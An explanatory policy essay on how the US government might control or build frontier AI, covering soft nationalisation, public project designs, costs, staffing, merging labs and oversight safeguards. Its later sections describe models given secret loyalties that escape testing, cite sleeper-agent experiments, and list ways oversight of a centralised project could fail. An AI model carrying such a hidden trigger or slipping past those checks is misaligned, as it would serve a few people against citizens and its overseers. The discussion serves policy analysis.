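In 2024, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI policy think tank, forecast soft nationalisation but stressed that they were not recommending it. They listed 13 groups of instruments, including oversight, limits on customers, staff rules and shareholdings. They expected the government to combine as many as it needed to satisfy its security concerns, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They argued that the companies were too large for a simple takeover and that too much of their other business depended on AI. American politicians also tend to prefer private competition.

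The Cairo Review took a similar view in June 2026 and described how government control might grow. The government would first demand information, then require permission for risky releases, and finally bring laboratories into classified work and decide who gets scarce chips and power. A model with alarming new abilities could speed this up, as could military dependence on AI, a Chinese breakthrough, or a major training project that officials learned about too late. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization". Cloud companies may also become part of the system, since Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

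The forecast fits much of what happened in 2026, but it is hard to prove wrong. If every test, contract and export rule counts as a step towards nationalisation, almost any policy confirms the forecast. Some decisions have also reduced government control, such as ending Biden's reporting requirement and repealing the diffusion rule.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed this kind of control. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies may develop new technology by default and the government uses existing laws to address harms as they appear. He credits this approach for America's lead in the internet industry, and warns that licensing tends to protect large companies from new competitors. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that worldwide controls on powerful computing would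 need intrusive surveillance and could be more dangerous than the risks they were meant to prevent.

Events in 2026 support part of Thierer's case. Officials used broadly worded laws against Anthropic in two disputes, and one federal judge found that they had punished the company for its opinions. His approach works less well for theft, because a court can't return stolen weights and the company may never discover the theft. His arguments are therefore stronger against open-ended power over releases and uses than against a clear rule that laboratories must protect their most dangerous models.

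Who prevails when a laboratory and the government disagree is a better test of control than the number of new controls. In 2026 the US government stopped a release for 18 days and dropped a supplier, but it did not get Anthropic to accept the contract terms it wanted, even after threatening to use the Defense Production Act. The government has shown that it can block a laboratory or refuse to buy from it, but there is no public case of it forcing one to build something against its will. A priority order for a retrained model would do that, and a golden share that let officials choose what a laboratory trains might too.

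## Designing a public project that can compete

A government that wants a model no company will build for it can try to build its own. It then has to decide who will own, run and guard the project, and who may release its models. It can make each decision separately, so "public AI" can mean anything from a supercomputer at a national laboratory to the seizure of OpenAI.

### Six designs

| Design | Owner | Operator | Who secures it | Who decides on release |
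|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | The federal government | A company or university group | The contractor, under federal rules | The responsible department |
| Joint venture with existing companies | The government and the companies | Mostly the companies' staff | Both, with help from security agencies | A joint board, or whoever the contract names |
| Allied partnership | Allied governments and companies | A lead contractor with subcontractors from several countries | American security agencies | The US government, after consulting its partners |
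| Single centralised project | The government, or companies under its control | Officials and company staff | The government | Senior officials, though a safety board could block training or internal use |
| Public developer alongside private ones | The government, for its own models only | Public employees | Each developer | Each developer, within the law |
| Nationalised laboratories | The government for research, local or regional bodies for computing | Public agencies | Not specified | A public agency that answers to Congress |

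The first design is already used for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, but a company, Triad National Security, manages it and employs the staff, who are not civil servants. In a joint venture, existing AI companies would contribute researchers, code and chips and keep part of the profit. The companies would want to sell models that officials might prefer to keep secret, so the founding contract would have to specify who decides whether to release a model.

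In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). It mainly asked Congress for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for priority access to supplies. This is closer to how the Pentagon buys aircraft from private companies than to the state ownership that the Manhattan Project comparison suggests.

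*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It would resemble the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which countries that paid more got more of the technology and the work. In a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership, and private developers would have to join it or work on smaller models.

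Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgement, and low feasibility could cancel out the allied project's five advantages.

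Allies would have little formal power in this partnership. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, because voting could end in deadlock or leave the Americans outvoted. Allies could object or leave, and they have some leverage because they are home to ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's chip factories. But after an American order cut their citizens off from two models overnight in June 2026, they would be wise to demand a written right to use what they had paid for. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have discussed the satellite consortium Intelsat as another template. Countries bought shares in Intelsat roughly in proportion to their use of it, and the shares carried votes.

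Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want a public developer that works alongside private ones. The government would build data centres, organise public data, train its own models and hire its own engineers. Private companies would keep operating, but under rules like those for railways and utilities. For example, a chipmaker might be barred from owning a model developer, and cloud providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal think existing American programmes are too small and depend too much on companies. The National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics computing power that companies contribute.

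The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic first fail in the market. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose splitting each company in two. National laboratories would take over the research, and the data centres would become something like public water or electricity utilities.

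### Security, democracy and economics

The commission bases its case on security, since it wants the United States to reach AGI before China. Belfield also cites peace and legitimacy as reasons, and thinks China would fear a surprise attack less if American leaders first had to persuade several allies to take part.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue for public AI on grounds of both security and democracy. Their strongest security argument is about dependence on suppliers more than theft. A government with only a few suppliers is subject to their owners' decisions, as Ukraine found when Elon Musk withheld Starlink satellite service from one of its military operations. They also want AI to serve public needs that aren't profitable to meet, such as improving veterans' benefits.

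Schneier and Sanders make an economic and democratic argument. They want models that are open, free of advertising and trained on properly licensed data, and they reject the race to AGI. Their plan could conflict with security, because China could download the weights if "open" means publishing them. A Mozilla paper that the Economic Security Project promotes also focuses on public goods. It proposes projects that don't require a frontier model, such as voice data in many languages and AI tools for start-ups.

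People sometimes use a security argument for a design it doesn't support. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that America builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and that AI should be no different. But private shipyards build the US Navy's ships, so the comparison supports careful contracting at least as well as it supports a government laboratory. The commentary doesn't commit to one form of development, and suggests government-led development, partnerships with research institutions or open-weight models made for defence.

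A project's purpose determines how good its models must be. A model for processing benefits can be a year behind the frontier and still be useful. A project meant to end the Pentagon's dependence on commercial AI suppliers has to come close to their best models, and one meant to beat China has to lead.

### What a project would cost

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October. The total is about $740 billion. Schneier and Sanders put federal spending on research of every kind at about $200 billion a year.

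The table below assumes $30,000 per chip and leaves out buildings, networks and electricity.

| What the government would pay for | Approximate cost | Compared with a year of federal research funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 chips, as in Los Alamos' Venado supercomputer | $77 million | 0.04 percent |
| 100,000 chips | $3 billion | 1.5 percent |
| 1 million chips, which need about a gigawatt | $30 billion | 15 percent |
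| The average capital spending of the four companies for one year | $185 billion | 93 percent |
| Their combined capital spending for one year | $740 billion | 3.7 times |
| All of Anthropic, at its value after one day of trading | $1.75 trillion | Nearly 9 times |

A public project would not have to match the companies' spending. Much of their money pays for computers that serve customers, and Amazon's total includes its shops and warehouses. A project that worked only for government agencies could put most of its chips into research and training. A million chips that last five years would cost $6 billion a year. Congress could afford that, but it is about 13 times the $455 million the Energy Department requested for its main AI initiative for 2025.

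The cost of staying at the frontier may also keep rising. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a leading cluster could need five gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If a government paid for one large cluster and then stopped, the cluster would soon be outdated.

Taking over an existing laboratory would cost far more than building a cluster. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and courts usually base this on market value. Anthropic alone would cost about $1.75 trillion. In 2024, Belfield already expected nationalisation at market prices to cost trillions.

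The government could later sell its shares in Anthropic and recover at least part of the purchase price. But much of the company's value comes from its customers and staff. If officials stopped public sales to keep the models secret, or if the best researchers left, the government would have paid for income or skills it no longer had. It also would not get all the chips Anthropic uses, because the company rents much of its computing power from other companies.

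Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of this cost by waiting for a collapse. In a partial precedent, the government took about 61 percent of General Motors during its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in 2013. But Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, before Anthropic went public, and investors have plainly not rejected that company.

Schneier and Sanders' plan has another problem even if the laboratories do fail. The two expect failure partly because competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. In that case the government could download those models too, and the main thing worth rescuing would be the staff. Yet the plan would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let those who objected leave.

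### Competing for chips

A new public buyer would have to wait in the same queue for chips as everyone else. Belfield proposes committing to buy the next generation of chips before they exist, which also suits the slow pace of government purchasing. Officials could instead use the Defense Production Act to put their order first.

Neither method immediately increases the supply of chips. If Nvidia has already sold all the chips it can make, sending 100,000 to a government laboratory leaves 100,000 fewer for companies whose models the government also uses. Adding a public developer alongside the private ones would therefore divide a scarce supply among more developers. A merged project would pool the chips its members already have, which is one of the better arguments for merging.

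If the government became the only buyer of the best chips, it could stop private frontier training without formally banning it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might permit this, but notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice without Congress or the courts. Chip companies would also resist losing their other customers.

### Lockwood's critique: pay, vetting and delay

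Sitaraman and Pascal expect public service to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Glenn Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls this "patently absurd". He worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving to the AI infrastructure business, so he knows both settings, but a public developer would compete with his current industry.

Lockwood argues that the government would have to pay researchers more than the president's $400,000 salary to match what the companies pay. The difficulty is more political than financial. A thousand researchers at $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, a third of the yearly cost of a million chips. A contractor-run laboratory could pay more than the civil service, but members of Congress would still have to defend the salaries to voters.

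Lockwood thinks money would not be enough anyway. In his experience, ambitious engineers dislike slow decisions, heavy procedure and colleagues who keep their jobs without doing much work. The Ash Center, a Harvard research centre that supports public AI, recommends recruiting specialists, training existing civil servants and sharing knowledge between agencies. These measures could produce good evaluators and informed buyers. They are less likely to supply the few people who know how to keep a frontier training run from failing, because companies can hire those people away as soon as they have learned.

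Security vetting would further shrink the pool of potential staff, because many of the laboratories' researchers are not American citizens. Many government sites admit only citizens, and some reject people with close relatives in a rival country. Belfield describes staff being vetted on their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, needing approval for foreign travel, and working in cramped, windowless offices where they can't bring their phones. Belfield expects such rules to harm recruitment and slow research.

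A project can limit this loss by requiring security clearances for fewer people. Those who handle the weights or the most valuable techniques would need full vetting, while others could work outside the secure site on published research, ordinary software or safety methods. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar arrangement for a team developing ways to verify treaties, since its work would reveal little about the models. Foreign-born researchers who have become citizens can get clearances, but slow checks on their families and travel could lead them to join a company instead.

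Work at a public data centre could also stop when Congress fails to pass a budget, a risk Lockwood raises. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. If $30 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $16 million, so a shutdown of that length would waste about $700 million. Congress could prevent this by approving several years of funding at once, and a contractor could keep paying its staff for a while, as Lockwood's employer did for him.

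Lockwood also thinks the government is best at developing technology that has no commercial market, such as Moon rockets and nuclear weapons. Where companies are already investing heavily, he would rather the government worked with them, as the Energy Department does when it buys supercomputers. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that a public developer would complement private ones, and that even a modest one would give officials an alternative when a supplier overcharged. This answers Lockwood only if the public model is good enough to use, because a company has little reason to cut its price when its customer's alternative is two years old.

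Some of Lockwood's confidence in companies now looks misplaced. He wrote that the sites training frontier models were at least as secure as classified data centres, but the recent security reviews and Anthropic's own risk report contradict this. He also asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a product over a disagreement with the government. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop two limits on military use comes close to that, although the Pentagon, not Anthropic, ended the relationship.

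Other governments combine public and private work in different ways. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study, co-written by Sitaraman, that found four common approaches in nine countries: buying AI from companies, coordinating networks of institutions, merging state and corporate interests, and providing a public option. Schneier and Sanders point to public laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These laboratories show that a state can build useful models, but none of the three countries has a public model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones.

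### What Los Alamos gained without building a model

The US government has already found a cheaper way to get a frontier model onto its own computers. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models to the national laboratories (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also use.

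Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025. By 28 August it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The laboratory's director called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

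Los Alamos needed a copy of o3's weights on its classified network to run the model there. Having that copy gives the government several benefits it might otherwise seek from a public project. Scientists can ask about nuclear weapons without sending their questions to a company's servers. Federal rules protect the copy, and OpenAI can't switch it off remotely, which the Pentagon feared Anthropic could do with its own model.

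The laboratory got this with a fairly small machine, Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. That is enough to run a large model for thousands of scientists but far too few to train a current one. If each chip did about as much work as an H100, Venado would take almost 17 months to repeat the 31 million chip-hours used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

Having a copy of an OpenAI model doesn't let Los Alamos decide what the company trains next, and securing that copy doesn't protect the ones in OpenAI's own data centres. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the laboratory needs the company's agreement to install each one. A better contract could require OpenAI to deliver new versions within a fixed time and let the government keep using the last one if the company went bankrupt or refused to continue.

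An arrangement like this meets most of an agency's needs if its main worries are secrecy and interruptions in service. It is not enough for a government that wants a model companies refuse to make, or wants to stop a dangerous one from being trained. It also requires more than one willing supplier. Officials could install models from two or three laboratories on the same network and spend the money saved on people who can test the models.

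### One project or several

A government that still wants to direct frontier development has to decide whether to merge the laboratories. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed the effects of this choice on racing, security and power.

A single project would have no American competitor to overtake it, so it could slow down when tests revealed a danger. But Hadshar and Davidson think merging the companies may achieve less than it seems to, because teams within one project can compete too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. If officials had to approve every larger training run, for example, they could pause training at all the companies at once. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

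Merging American laboratories and pooling their chips might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for safety work. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop development near the end of the race.

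A merger would leave fewer systems to secure but create a more tempting target. The merged project would also need more staff and buildings as its work grew, and if it expanded enough, it could give spies more ways in than the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to try harder. This matters to anyone who mainly fears terrorists or criminals with a stolen model.

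They worry most about power. A single project would have no competitor to expose its abuses and no commercial need to sell its best models widely. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A government could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But officials could end this arrangement whenever they liked, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to survive.

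Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but they call the answer very uncertain and their paper a rough research note. They would reconsider if only a merged project could be made secure, if regulating separate companies proved hopeless, or if China turned out to be unable to speed up. Their view also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a pause.

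One argument against the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable is that two developers can share the market and both make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Costs may still reduce the number of leading developers to two or three, but a government doesn't have to reduce it to one.

One design in their paper falls between the two. A central project would do only the basic training and safety tests, and share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would avoid separate races to train the largest model, while customers could still choose between suppliers. But the arrangement would depend on the central project sharing its models, and the people running the project would see each new one first.

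### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines what could happen if AI did their work. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could make a large AI workforce loyal to themselves, where human staff might obey the law or their conscience.
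- Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that ordinary tests don't reveal.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems, leaving everyone else without comparable means to resist.

The people best placed to abuse control of frontier AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects building it. Private ownership alone therefore doesn't protect against this, since a company far ahead of the others could also abuse its position. A single state project would bring all three groups together.

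No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument is based on reasoning about future systems. Parts of it can already be tested, and the "sleeper agent" experiments make a hidden loyalty technically plausible. The remedies include stricter oversight of frontier projects, clear principles for how governments use AI, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is impossible once the government has merged all the suppliers into one.

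### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States could make centralised AI development safer, without taking a position on whether it should centralise. The main proposal is for Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid a larger training run or a new internal use of a model. Appointments could follow the rules for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

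The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, before they started training a model, moved on to post-training, used the model internally or gave it more access. A large majority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to make such a case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

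Any member of the technical staff could also order a short pause in a training run, much as any worker can stop the line at a Toyota factory. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. A saboteur could abuse this power, but a false alarm would delay training by only hours, while waiting for permission in a real emergency could do far more harm. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to an independent panel, anonymously if they wished.

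Two further teams would monitor the project from inside. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate group would estimate the risk at each stage but would not decide how to respond, so that a wish to continue did not influence the estimate.

These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than abuse, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the report's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, while other officials decided how to use it. The board could therefore approve a reliable, obedient model that a president then used against political opponents.

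| Danger | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders continue with an unsafe model to stay ahead | The board must approve each major step | The president replaces members who object |
| Staff see a danger but say nothing | Emergency stops and protected dissent | People fear for their careers or clearances |
| A few people keep the best models for themselves | Several companies receive recent models | The project withholds them on security grounds |
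| Someone plants a secret loyalty | Outside experts inspect the model and its training data | The inspectors don't find the trigger |
| Officials turn the model against citizens | Congress and the courts can see records of its use | Secrecy rules keep the records from them |

The first failure could realistically happen. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board. Congress could write strong protections into the law, but a president might ignore them or persuade a court to strike them down. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey such limits once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no convincing answer.

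Belfield describes how chips could be designed to start a large training run only after several parties had each approved it with a digital key. If Congress, an allied government and the safety board each held a key, the president could not begin a run alone. This system would have to be built into the chips years in advance, and it would not control the use of a finished model. To control use, Congress could require separate approval before anyone used the model for surveillance or military operations inside the country. It could also give people outside the president's chain of command a copy of the records.
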